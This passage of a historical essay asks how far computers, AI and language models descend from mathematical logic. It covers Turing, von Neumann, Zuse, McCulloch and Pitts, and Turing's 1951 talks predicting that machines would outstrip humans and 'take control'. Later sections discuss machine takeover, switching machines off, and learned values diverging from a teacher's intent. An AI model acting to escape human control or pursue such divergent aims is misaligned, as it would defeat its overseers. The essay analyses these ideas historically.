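Haigh suggests comparing Turing's paper with the EDVAC report. Turing's paper is about the limits of mathematical proof. Its machine has no numbered memory cells, and its instructions do not have the form programmers use, in which a code for an operation (such as "add") comes before the address of the number to be added. The EDVAC report includes both features, along with separate units for arithmetic, control and memory. Haigh says nothing in the report would have been different if Turing had never written his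 paper, except perhaps the notation for circuits, which von Neumann took from a 1943 paper on nerve cells.

People who credit Turing often have in mind the idea that a program stored like data can alter itself. Haigh replies that Turing never described a machine that changes its own instructions, and that von Neumann, in his report, expressly forbade changing any part of an instruction except the address. Copeland and Sommaruga agree with Haigh about most of this. They say that the 1936 machine could easily have produced new instructions from old ones, but that Turing did not mention the possibility at the time. He first described it in his ACE design at the end of 1945. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much a general idea counts compared with a workable design.

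The idea of storing instructions may also have come from Eckert. In 1944 he thought of storing them as numbers in a device he had developed for radar, a tube of mercury in which pulses circulate until the machine needs them. Mauchly and Arthur Burks, another member of the team, both recalled that the group had discussed this before von Neumann's first visit. These memories are as late as Frankel's, and Eckert, for one, was bitter about what he called von Neumann's "way of taking credit for the work of others". But if the memories are accurate, the idea came from an engineer looking for a faster way to program.

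### Von Neumann between Gödel and EDVAC

Von Neumann is the only person who worked on Hilbert's programme, heard Gödel announce his result, and then helped to design the modern computer. In the 1920s he published his own axioms for set theory and proved that a limited part of arithmetic was consistent. At Königsberg in September 1930 he presented Hilbert's position, and he seems to have grasped Gödel's announcement faster than anyone else in the room. In November he wrote to Gödel that he had found the second incompleteness theorem for himself. Gödel had already submitted a paper that included it, and von Neumann left the credit to him.

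Corry writes in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers* (2017) that von Neumann deliberately abandoned his work on the foundations of mathematics as soon as he learned of Gödel's results.

Corry finds no evidence for the story, common in popular accounts, that Turing and von Neumann planned the computer together at Princeton. Turing was there from 1936 to 1938, while von Neumann was a professor. When Turing arrived, he wrote home that there were few "logic people" around that year, and he listed von Neumann among the other mathematicians. In 1937 von Neumann recommended him for a fellowship because of his work on almost periodic functions and continuous groups, without mentioning computable numbers. Few people came when Turing lectured on his paper, and only two wrote to ask for a copy. In 1938 von Neumann offered him a job as his assistant, but Turing went back to Cambridge.

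Copeland and Sommaruga state that von Neumann had read Turing's 1936 paper before the war, citing a 1976 interview with his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Even if he had, Corry sees no sign that he took an interest in computing machines until his war work required enormous calculations about explosions. In the summer of 1944 he happened to meet Herman Goldstine, the army's representative on the ENIAC project, at a railway station, and Goldstine told him about the machine.

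Copeland and Sommaruga suggest that logic could also have influenced von Neumann in another way. Gödel had turned formulas into numbers, and EDVAC would store instructions as numbers, so they think von Neumann's knowledge of Gödel and Turing "could hardly fail" to have helped him see the value of the idea. They admit that no letter or diary from the time proves this. The suggestion is plausible, but it explains at most why von Neumann liked the idea, since Eckert had reached it without him.

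More recently the historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley published three lectures on high-speed computing that von Neumann wrote in the second half of 1945. The lectures show that by then he understood the universal machine thoroughly and could explain it very clearly. He called the idea "simple and neat", but warned that the comparison with a real computer breaks down, because "one cannot wait for the machine to go all eternity for his answer". Haigh and Priestley were struck that he nevertheless left the universal machine out of his detailed work on EDVAC and his appeals for money to build such computers. They concluded that he valued Turing's machine as a theory of what can be computed but did not use it as a guide to design.

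In June 1946, however, von Neumann, Burks and Goldstine wrote in a paper on the Princeton computer that "formal-logical" work had shown "in abstracto" that stored instructions can control any sequence of operations. Burks later told Copeland that the remark referred to Turing.

Edgar Daylight (2020), a historian of computing, answered Haigh and Priestley on his website. He accepts that numbered memory did not come from Turing, and that neither von Neumann nor anyone else needed the 1936 paper to reach the stored-program computer. But he objects to their assumption that any real influence would show up in the design documents. Engineers know many things they never write down, and von Neumann introduced Turing's machine in his lecture as one of two systems of logic "which could be used in building a computing machine". Daylight also gives examples of designers who did make the connection. The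 Dutch engineer Willem van der Poel cited Turing in 1952 while looking for the simplest computer that would still be universal. At about the same time, Claude Shannon and Edward Moore at Bell Labs were simplifying universal machines with a view to possible uses in complex calculators.

Daylight is right that silence does not prove there was no influence. But the claim of descent needs positive evidence, and he offers only a working hypothesis that Turing's writings shaped von Neumann's approach. His examples from the 1950s are also too late to explain EDVAC.

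Logicians did contribute a taste for economy. De Mol, Bullynck and Daylight (2017), in *Less is more in the Fifties*, call this logical minimalism: the search for the smallest set of axioms or operations that will do the job. Turing kept the hardware of the ACE very simple and left the difficult work to the programmer. Harry Huskey, who had worked on the ACE, copied much of its design for a commercial computer, the Bendix G-15. Earlier, in 1938, Shannon had used the algebra of the nineteenth-century logician George Boole to simplify circuits of electrical switches, which is a clear debt to logic but has nothing to do with Gödel or Turing. Logical minimalism had a limited effect on computer design. De Mol and colleagues found that early designers chose the number of instructions by what users needed, not by any principle of logic.

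### Babbage and Zuse

At least two people invented a general-purpose computer without Turing's paper, so people didn't need the paper to invent one. One was Charles Babbage, who in the 1830s began to design the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards. He never finished it, but Turing wrote in 1950 that it was universal.

Konrad Zuse, a civil engineer in Berlin, wanted a machine to do what he called the "big and awful calculations" of his profession. In 1941 he completed the Z3 in his parents' living room, using about 2,000 telephone relays. It was the first working general-purpose computer controlled by a program, which it read from punched film. Zuse said he did not hear of Turing's paper until 1948.

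Copeland and Sommaruga reply that Babbage and Zuse had the idea of a machine that could do many different jobs, but not of one that can carry out every step-by-step procedure, and that it takes Turing's definition to see that their machines came close to this. That is a fair point about the theory, but it means that an engineer can build such a machine without the theory, which explains what he has built. Neither the Analytical Engine nor the Z3 kept its program in memory, but Zuse had thought of doing so. In a 1936 patent application he mentioned storing instructions, and in 1938 he sketched what he called "living plans", in which the results of a calculation would affect the running program.

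Zuse left out of his machines the idea of letting a calculation act on its own program. In the 1970s he recalled that this had seemed to him like "making a contract with the devil", because once a calculation can do so, "nobody is able to foresee what will happen". This is very close to one of today's worries about AI. A recollection from decades later is weak evidence of what Zuse felt in 1938, but if he remembered correctly, an engineer who knew nothing of Turing's work was already uneasy about programs that nobody could predict.

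### How Turing became the founder

Most computer builders of the 1940s paid little attention to Turing's 1936 paper. It became famous after the machines existed, when computer scientists needed a theory. *Why Did Computer Science Make a Hero out of Turing?* (Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol, 2015) traces this fame to a few members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. In the 1950s John Carr, Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis wanted to connect programming with modern logic. They had learned about Turing's machine largely from a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, which presented a revised version of the machine. The universal machine gave them a way to express what programmers had already discovered, that tasks done in hardware can also be done in software, and vice versa.

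In 1965 an ACM committee proposed an annual lecture in honour of Alan Turing, whose first name it misspelled as "Allen". The following year the chairman of the awards committee recommended a prize to improve the ACM's professional image, and suggested naming it after von Neumann or Turing. The ACM chose Turing and gave the first award to Perlis, one of its former presidents. Bullynck and colleagues speculate that it passed over von Neumann because he seemed too close to hardware, and perhaps also to Cold War politics. Turing's fame grew again from the 1970s, when the British government released details of his codebreaking, and in 2012 more than a hundred academic meetings marked the centenary of his birth.

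Turing's theory remains just as important, but this history explains why the link from logic to the computer now looks so natural. Computer scientists made the 1936 paper the foundation of their subject about twenty years after Turing wrote it. Textbooks therefore start with the theory, and readers have assumed that the computer developed from it.

### AI built on logic

The first AI programs drew much more directly on logic. In 1954 Davis programmed von Neumann's Princeton computer to run Mojżesz Presburger's decision procedure for arithmetic without multiplication. The procedure had come out of the research around Hilbert's programme. Davis's program proved that the sum of two even numbers is even, which he later described as its great triumph.

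Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw followed in 1956 with the Logic Theorist, which many historians consider the first AI program. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*. One of them states that if P implies not-P, then not-P. The program could start from the axiom "if P or P, then P" and put not-P in place of P:

If not-P or not-P, then not-P.

*Principia* defines "P implies Q" as "not-P or Q", so "not-P or not-P" is another way of writing "P implies not-P". Replacing the first with the second gives the theorem. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. It used rules of thumb, such as working backwards from the goal, because trying every possible proof would have taken far too long and because Newell and Simon wanted to know how people solve problems.

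The program needed the idea of a formal system and took its axioms from Russell and Whitehead, but it did not need Gödel's or Turing's results. All its theorems belonged to propositional logic, which is decidable and contains no arithmetic, so those results do not apply to it. The logician Hao Wang illustrated this in 1958 with a program that used methods from proof theory to prove all of the more than two hundred propositional theorems in *Principia* in only a few minutes of computing.

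Turing's result matters more for programs that use "all" and "some". In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a method of proof that became standard in the field. It relies on a theorem that Jacques Herbrand proved in 1930 while working on Hilbert's programme. Resolution will eventually find a proof of any provable formula, but it may run for ever on a formula that is not provable. Church and Turing had shown that no method can avoid this in every case, so programmers set a time limit. This kind of AI took its language and methods from logic, along with a proof of what those methods cannot do.

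John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, drew on logic too. He proposed in 1958 that programs should store knowledge of the world as logical sentences and deduce what to do from them. His programming language Lisp, which AI researchers used for decades, took a notation from Church's lambda calculus. To show that Lisp was neater than Turing's machines, McCarthy wrote a universal Lisp function, one that could carry out any other. He meant it as theory, but his colleague Steve Russell realised that it would work as a program and coded it by hand. In this case Turing's idea of a universal machine did pass into working AI software, as McCarthy described.

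Logic-based AI did not lead to today's best-known systems. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies and universities built "expert systems" from hundreds or thousands of rules that specialists dictated. The rules were expensive to write, they failed in situations nobody had foreseen, and no one could write down the rules for recognising a face. Undecidability had very little to do with these failures. Logic is still used where the goal is exact proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024), for example, uses a neural network to suggest proofs in a language called Lean, which checks every step. Lean's rules descend from Russell's method of blocking his own paradox.

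### Neural networks

The line of work that does lead to today's language models also began with logicians' tools. In *A logical calculus of the ideas immanent in nervous activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician of about twenty, observed that a nerve cell either fires or does not, just as a statement is either true or false. In their model, a cell fires if enough of the cells connected to it have just fired. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to fire, and "or" if one is enough. An input that stops a cell from firing provides "not". By combining such cells, one can build a network for any expression of propositional logic.

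McCulloch and Pitts list only three references, all by logicians: Rudolf Carnap's *The Logical Syntax of Language*, a textbook by Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, and *Principia Mathematica*. They list nothing by Gödel or Turing, but they mention Turing machines towards the end of the paper. They assert without proof that a network with a tape and the means to read and write on it can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can.

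Accounts conflict on how McCulloch and Pitts knew of Turing's work. In *Warren and Walter*, a friend who helped draw the paper's figures recalled that neither man knew Turing's article at the time, and that Pitts probably learned of it in 1944. According to the *Introduction to Volume I* of McCulloch's collected works, the two arrived "quite independently" at the idea of the nervous system as a logical machine. This cannot be entirely right, because Turing's name is in the printed text of 1943. In 1948, in the discussion after von Neumann's lecture on automata, McCulloch said that he had only got started in the right direction when he saw Turing's paper. His statement deserves more weight because it is earlier and goes against his own claim to originality.

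Turing therefore probably influenced McCulloch and Pitts, and his influence may explain what was new about their work. Piccinini (2004) notes that an active community of biophysicists was already studying networks of neurons mathematically in 1943, and that McCulloch and Pitts added logic and Turing's notion of computation. The historian Tara Abraham likewise sees conceptual connections between their paper and Turing's machine, and an effect on von Neumann's later work. Von Neumann took the circuit notation in the EDVAC report from their paper. But its central result, that networks of their model neurons can compute the expressions of propositional logic, can be proved without Turing's or Gödel's results.

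McCulloch and Pitts's networks also lacked a practical way to learn, the most important feature of modern networks. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between brain cells grow stronger when the cells are active together. In 1958 another psychologist, Frank Rosenblatt, described the perceptron, a network that learns from its mistakes. Suppose it has to tell crosses from circles. It adds up the weights of its active sensors and answers "cross" if the total is above a threshold. If it misses a cross, the training procedure raises the weights of those sensors, and if it mistakes a circle for a cross, the procedure lowers them. Rosenblatt explained that he formulated his model "in terms of probability theory rather than symbolic logic" because logic was poorly suited to systems whose exact wiring nobody knows.

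Perceptrons have limits too, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out in 1969. The simplest example is a perceptron with two inputs that should fire if exactly one of them is on. If its weights are *a* and *b* and its threshold is *t*, then *t* must be at least 0 for the perceptron to stay silent when both inputs are off. For it to fire for each input alone, *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, and so greater than *t*, and the perceptron also fires when both inputs are on. Like Turing's proof, this one shows that a machine cannot do something, but the limit is very different because an extra layer of cells removes it, whereas no additional programming can solve the halting problem.

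To train networks with several layers, researchers needed to work out how much each weight had contributed to an error. Backpropagation does this by using the chain rule of calculus to pass the error back from the output, layer by layer. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular for neural networks in 1986. It does not work with the all-or-none cells of 1943. A tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference to whether such a cell fires, so calculus can't be used to tell which way to adjust the weight. Researchers had to replace the sudden switch with a smooth curve, which meant giving up the all-or-none firing that had allowed McCulloch and Pitts to treat neurons as logic.

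Language models are large networks trained in this way to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. If a model gives the correct word a probability of one quarter, its error is −log₂(¼) = 2 bits, and at one half the error falls to 1 bit. Training adjusts billions of weights to reduce the average error. This measure of error comes from Shannon's theory of information (1948). Modelling text by the probability of what comes next goes back to the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who in 1913 counted how often vowels and consonants follow each other in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Since 2017 most language models have used a design called the transformer, in which the network learns which earlier words to take into account. Language models otherwise rely on calculus, linear algebra, fast chips and a great deal of text.

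Histories of the wider field show the same mixture. *The Scientific Conceptualization of Information* (Aspray, 1985) traces information science to physics, psychology and electrical engineering as well as mathematical logic. According to *The New Machine*, even Turing's 1948 proposal for networks organised by training was only loosely connected to the logic of the 1930s.

### Using a computer and depending on a theorem

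The fact that all this software runs on computers does not show that it descends from mathematical logic, even though every computer is a practical version of Turing's universal machine. Weather forecasting relies on computers too. In 1950 von Neumann and a group of meteorologists used ENIAC to make the first forecasts by electronic computer, and nobody concludes that meteorology descends from the decision problem. Forecasters need a machine that does arithmetic quickly, not a proof that some questions are beyond every machine.

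The same goes for language models. If Turing had been wrong, and a mechanical procedure could decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable, mathematics would be very different, but a computer would still multiply the same numbers and a language model would predict the same next word. Researchers have proved that certain idealised neural networks can simulate any Turing machine, but engineers had already designed such networks for other reasons.

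The universal machine supports the argument that a computer could in principle do whatever a human brain does, but that argument also needs the premise that a step-by-step method can reproduce thinking. Engineers can build a language model without accepting the premise or the argument.

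## How did Turing come to expect machines to take control?

In the decade after his 1936 paper, Turing came to believe that a step-by-step method can reproduce thinking, which the paper had not argued. In 1951 he gave two talks about what might follow if he was right. The texts he wrote between 1936 and 1951 show where his reasoning began to rely on logic and where it stopped doing so.

### Intuition and ingenuity

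In 1938 Turing finished a doctoral thesis at Princeton, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, under Alonzo Church. It starts from the fact that when a system's unprovable sentence is added as a new axiom, the larger system has an unprovable sentence of its own. One can keep adding such sentences, and after infinitely many additions collect all the new axioms into a single system and begin again. Ordinals are the numbers mathematicians use to count the steps in such a series. Turing wanted to know whether the series would eventually prove every truth the first system could not.

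Turing showed that every true statement of one important class has a proof in some system reachable by adding axioms. These statements have the form "every whole number passes this test", where a machine can apply the test to any given number. But there are many ways to describe an infinite series of additions, and only some of the descriptions are sound. No machine can pick out the sound ones in every case, so a mathematician who takes this route still has to see for himself that a description is sound.

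Turing called this kind of seeing "intuition", meaning spontaneous judgments that do not come from conscious reasoning. He used "ingenuity" for the skill of arranging a proof so that each step needs only a judgment nobody would doubt. Gödel's theorem had ended the hope that a finite list of rules would make intuition unnecessary. Turing also remarked that intuitive judgments are often, but by no means always, correct. Nine years later, he made human error central to his defence of thinking machines.

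In his thesis, Turing left open whether a machine could have intuition. He described an imaginary "oracle" that answers questions no machine can answer, but he used it to classify problems and did not claim that mathematicians have one.

### Fair play for the machine

At the end of 1945, in his design for the ACE, Turing briefly discussed chess and wrote that a machine might show intelligence if one accepted the risk of occasional serious mistakes.

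In February 1947 he applied the same idea to Gödel's theorem, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He began with an argument against his own view, now known as the mathematical objection. No machine can separate the provable formulas of certain systems from the unprovable ones, so any machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. A mathematician would look for new methods and ought eventually to reach a decision about any given formula. The mathematician therefore seems able to do something no machine can.

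Turing replied that this comparison is unfair. The theorems apply to a machine that never gives a wrong answer, but mathematicians make mistakes when they try new methods, and people forgive them and let them try again. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, is an example. A simple program can watch another program for a million steps and, if it has not stopped by then, answer "runs for ever". This program always gives an answer, though sometimes a wrong one. Turing's theorem rules out a program that answers correctly in every case, but it doesn't limit how clever a program can be if it is allowed to guess.

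Turing added an example in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. In one story, a teacher asked the young Carl Friedrich Gauss to add 15, 18, 21 and so on up to 54, and he immediately wrote down 483. Presumably he noticed that the fourteen numbers form seven pairs, each adding up to 69. Turing imagined the teacher setting several sums of this kind, and then one in which the numbers rise by 11 from 23 to 199, except that the ninth is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might miss the change, use his shortcut and answer 1,887. A duller child who added the numbers one by one would probably get the right answer, 1,888. Gauss would have made the mistake because he was intelligent enough to look for a pattern.

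The best-known version of the reply is in the philosophy journal *Mind*, where Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation. He made two further points there. Nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines. And a person who catches one machine out has beaten only that machine, since another may be able to answer the question that defeated the first. (The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later tried to revive the objection.)

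Turing's reply works as a defence. Anyone who uses Gödel's theorem to argue that machines cannot think has to show that human mathematicians are reliable in a way that the theorem rules out for machines, and Turing had good reason to doubt that. But the reply gives no reason to believe that an intelligent machine is possible. Many fallible machines are not intelligent, so Turing still needed to explain how a machine could make mistakes and be intelligent.

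### Pupils and teachers

Turing's explanation was that machines could learn from experience, and so improve instead of repeating the same mistakes for ever. In the 1947 lecture he imagined a computer that could change its own instructions. After it had run for some time, its program might be unrecognisable but still do useful work. He compared the machine to a pupil who had learned much from his master but added much more by his own efforts, and said we would then have to call it intelligent.

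The order of Turing's lecture suggests that Gödel's theorem did not lead him to learning machines. He compares the machine to a pupil first, and brings in the theorem afterwards as a possible objection. He also had a practical reason to want learning machines, because writing every instruction for a mind by hand would take far too long.

In his 1948 report, Turing described an early scheme for training a machine by reward and punishment. The machine's table of instructions has gaps. When the machine reaches a gap, it fills it at random and uses the new entry provisionally. A "pain" signal from the trainer cancels all provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Turing also considered a robot with cameras, wheels and an electronic brain, which would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself. He noted that the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious.

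By 1950 Turing was recommending that programmers imitate a child's mind and then educate it. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), a study of his remarks on the future of machines, quotes his comparison of this process with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Turing expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter can choose changes intelligently instead of waiting to see what survives.

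Turing also wrote in the 1950 article that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas a programmer doing ordinary calculations tries to know the machine's state at every moment. His example did not even involve learning. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for a number they had not yet tried.

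This comes close to the worry that people may be unable to check their machines. Turing's observation was about complexity and how little an outsider can see. He did not derive it from undecidability, though he had proved the relevant theorem himself, and it would be just as true if the halting problem were solvable.

In the same article Turing asked whether a machine's thinking could feed on itself. If a stray neutron enters a small atomic pile, the disturbance it causes dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Most human minds resemble the small pile, in that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few produce a whole theory. Turing wondered whether a machine could be made to do so, and did not claim to know. (I. J. Good's intelligence explosion has a similar shape, with new machines in place of new ideas.)

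### "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory"

Turing's prediction that machines would take control comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk he gave to the '51 Society, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. He set out to challenge the commonplace "You cannot make a machine to think for you". The talk is the best single piece of evidence for the popular story that modern worries about AI descend from mathematical logic, because in a few pages it goes from mathematical logic to machines taking control.

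Turing begins by saying that most people know only machines that do one job repeatedly, so they naturally accept the commonplace that machines cannot think, but mathematical logicians cannot accept it because they know that a machine could do something close to thinking. It could check a proof in *Principia Mathematica*, or search for a proof or disproof of any formula in that system. If neither exists, the machine will search forever, but mathematicians can also search without a result, as they had then done for three hundred years with Fermat's last theorem.

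Turing then cites Gödel and accepts that, however the machine is built, it will fail to answer in some cases where a mathematician could. This concedes more to the objector than the 1950 article does. But he adds that the machine's answers are reliable, while the mathematician sometimes makes mistakes, and he believes the ability to find an entirely new method comes with such mistakes. His evidence is a plausible observation, not a theorem, that the most reliable people do not usually come up with new methods.

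Turing then makes his main claim, that one can build machines that simulate the human mind very closely, mistakes included. He does not try to prove it, and doubts that anyone can except by building such a machine. He adds that printing truths would not be enough for success. A machine that printed every possible statement would eventually print every truth, but it would also print about as many falsehoods, so its verdicts would be worthless.

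Turing does not return to logic after this, and the middle section of the talk is about education. A schoolmaster who knows nothing about the machine's inner workings teaches it English and games such as chess and Go. The machine records everything that happens to it and uses "indexes of experiences" to look up similar situations, what it did in them, and whether the outcome was good or bad. At first it might choose whatever has the most votes in its favour. Later it might investigate its own rules of choice and find better ones. The schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and over time the machine comes to treat things regularly associated with pleasure as desirable too. Copeland points out in his abstract of the talk that the indexes appear nowhere else in Turing's writings.

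This part sketches a reasonable design. It supports the claim that a machine could improve with experience, but not the claim that it could reach the human level. Turing seems to have known this, because he starts the final paragraph by asking his listeners to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines are a genuine possibility. Everything he says about the consequences depends on that assumption.

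He then gives two reasons why machine thinking, once started, would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to each other to sharpen their wits. These reasons have some force, because a machine that never dies does not have to start its education again every generation. But they do not establish how fast the machines would improve or whether they would run into limits. Progress in universities is sometimes slow, even though clever people have sharpened each other's wits there for centuries.

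In the last and shortest step of his argument, Turing concludes that the machines will take control "at some stage", and refers his listeners to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). This conclusion needs a premise that he does not state, perhaps that the more intelligent party always ends up in charge, or that people would hand over one decision after another because the machines decided better. Either premise might be true, but Turing argues for neither.

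He also does not discuss machines whose aims conflict with ours. The two keys may make a present-day reader uneasy, since a machine that has learned to value whatever accompanied pleasure may end up valuing something its teacher never intended. Turing mentions only an advantage, that the schoolmaster could eventually stop using the cane because an angry expression would be enough.

### "Can Digital Computers Think?"

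The other talk of 1951 contains a more careful argument and a milder prediction. Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May and repeated on 3 July, defends the view that it is not altogether unreasonable to describe computers as brains. The argument depends directly on the universal machine:

1. A digital computer with a suitable program, enough memory and enough speed can imitate any machine whose behaviour is open to calculation.
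2. Suppose that some machine deserves to be called a brain, for example one that copies the workings of a human brain.
3. If that machine's behaviour is open to calculation, a suitably programmed digital computer can imitate it, and so deserves the name too.

Turing himself pointed out the argument's weakness, which is that it assumes someone could in principle predict a brain's behaviour by calculation. Nobody knew how to do this, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes it impossible even in theory. The 1936 paper cannot settle whether it is possible, because that is a question about physics and biology.

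Near the end, Turing raises the danger, again as a conditional. If a machine can think, he says, it might think more intelligently than we do. Even if we could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. Pigs or rats might also overtake us, but we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer that we no longer worry about it. Turing considers the danger from machines closer. If it comes at all, he says, it will almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which makes it "remote but not astronomically remote".

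The two talks are compatible, since the May broadcast is about how soon thinking machines might arrive and the heretical talk is about what would happen afterwards. But in the broadcast the threat is mostly to human pride, and people may still be able to switch the machines off. In the heretical talk Turing does not mention an off switch, and he expects the machines to take control "at some stage" once they exist.

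### From computability or from Butler?

On one reading of these texts, computability gave Turing the premise that a machine could think, and his prediction builds on that premise. The May broadcast is good evidence for this reading because its main argument depends on universality. Universality also brought the prospect much nearer, since it meant that an artificial mind would not need a new kind of machine. Turing thought that the computer in Manchester was already the right kind, though it needed more memory and a program that nobody yet knew how to write. He had written in 1948 that the universal machine replaces the engineering of many different machines with the "office work" of programming one.

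On the other reading, the prediction comes from Butler and from Turing's expectations about learning, and no theorem supports it. The evidence for Butler's influence is also good. The bibliography of the 1950 article lists "The Book of the Machines", the chapters of *Erewhon* about machines that evolve and come to dominate people. In her memoir *Alan M. Turing* (1959), Turing's mother, Sara, recalled that he was particularly fond of the novel, though she said only that it had "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Martin Davis, in his foreword to the 2012 edition, calls Turing "a man that she failed to understand on so many levels". But she was in a good position to know what he read in his teens, before he had heard of the decision problem. Gonçalves adds that Nicholas Furbank, one of Turing's two closest friends, published a book on Butler in 1948, the year he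 met Turing.

Turing's argument in the May broadcast depends on the universal machine, but someone could expect thinking machines on other grounds. Butler did so in 1872, and Turing's own networks of 1948, which a trainer would organise by rewards, need not be universal before their training starts. Gödel's theorem makes Turing's case harder, because it is the basis of the most serious mathematical objection to it. The heretical talk's prediction that machines will outstrip us does not depend on Butler, but its only account of how they would come to rule comes from him.

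So each reading is right about part of the argument. Computability supported Turing's first premise, that machines can match human thought. His belief that they would surpass us rested on ordinary reasoning about learning, long life and conversation. He offered a literary reference for the claim that they would take control. The argument therefore depends less on mathematical logic as it approaches the part that frightens people.

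It also seems that people could make the connection with Butler without Turing's help. In a June 1949 interview about sonnets, Turing told *The Times* that he did not see why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms in any field. Three days later the paper printed a letter in response from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, who warned that we might have to guard ourselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians", against hostile machines. Trethowan's warning came two years before Turing publicly predicted that machines would take control.

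### Was he joking?

Turing may not have meant any of this as a warning. In the *Times* interview he had said that the comparison with human poets was a little unfair, because a sonnet written by a machine "will be better appreciated by another machine". His friend Robin Gandy called the 1950 article "propaganda", meant to make people take computers seriously, and remembered Turing giggling as he read parts of it aloud. Copeland described the predictions of 1951 as "comic-strip stuff", and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot read them as "gentle mockery" with a serious edge.

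Gonçalves thinks the jokes are satire, which he defines as irony with a point, and that their targets were intellectuals who valued their position above independent thought. He notes that similar remarks occur in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951. In the 1947 lecture Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into masters, who plan its programs, and servants, who feed it cards. He expected the machine to take over the work of both in time, but thought the masters might refuse to let it and protect their jobs with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In 1948 Turing wrote that intellectual people are as unwilling as anyone to admit a rival, and "have more to lose". In 1951 he again described intellectuals as afraid of being put out of a job.

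In November 1946 the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* that computers can do only what their users instruct them to do. Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson and Turing's director at the National Physical Laboratory, agreed and added that they would never replace thought. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson attacked the idea of thinking machines in a public lecture, partly because he thought it encouraged harmful political dogmas. According to Gonçalves, Turing hoped that learning machines, raised by private owners rather than by states or companies, would expose men like these and help spread power more widely.

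The first half of Gonçalves's reading is convincing. It explains that in 1947 the "very real danger" was the behaviour of the masters, not of the machines, which readers who know only the quotation about taking control will miss. The second half goes well beyond the evidence. Turing does not say in any of the passages Gonçalves quotes that intelligent machines would distribute power, and Gonçalves admits that Turing preferred to raise such matters in passing. The reading also fits the May broadcast badly, since Turing says there that we should feel humbled "as a species", which includes the servants.

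The passages can be satire and still make a sincere prediction. Gonçalves himself believes that Turing thought such machines were really possible, and a writer can satirize frightened professors while believing that what they fear will happen. *Erewhon* is also a satire, and Turing drew on it for a claim about the future.

Someone who warns of a danger normally wants people to avoid it, but Turing never suggested that anyone should build these machines more slowly, more safely or not at all. In the 1950 article he considered the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful. He said that it called for consolation more than refutation, and that people might seek consolation in the transmigration of souls. He was making a forecast, and seems to have been fairly cheerful about it. Later readers could still turn the forecast into a warning by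 leaving out the cheerfulness, provided they came across it, and a satire can start a serious tradition in this way.

### Who could have read it?

Turing's most alarming texts were long his least accessible. The publication dates below are from *A full listing of Turing's papers*, on his biographer Andrew Hodges's website.

| Text | What it has on machines overtaking people | First in print |
|---|---|---|
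| Lecture to the London Mathematical Society, 1947 | The computer takes over from masters and servants | 1986 |
| *Intelligent Machinery*, 1948 | People do not want rivals in intellectual power | 1968 |
| *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, 1950 | Machines may compete with people in all intellectual fields | 1950, reprinted 1956 |
| *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, about 1951 | Machines outstrip us and take control | 1959, in Sara Turing's memoir |
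| *Can Digital Computers Think?*, 1951 | Machines might be more intelligent than we are | 1999 |

Sara Turing included the heretical talk in her 1959 memoir, according to the listing. The talk can look like a discovery of the 1990s because the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in 1996 as a "posthumous essay", in a new feature for documents that were "otherwise not readily available". The volume of Turing's collected works on machine intelligence had left out both talks of 1951. The memoir did not make the heretical talk widely known. The publisher of the 2012 edition says the book had been unavailable for many years, and few people outside mathematics had heard of Turing before the 1970s.

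Some people could learn Turing's views without reading him. The '51 Society's regular panel included Max Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematician Peter Hilton, who had worked with Turing during the war. Anyone in Britain with a radio could have heard the May broadcast. Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster who became one of the first computer scientists, heard it and wrote to Turing about it. But according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics website, no recording of Turing's voice survives, so after July 1951 the talk existed only as a typescript and in people's memories. The BBC also gave its listeners other reasons to think about mechanical minds. *Brains, tortoises and octopuses* (Jones, 2016) describes a decade of post-war programmes on computers, the new science of cybernetics and the electrical activity of the brain.

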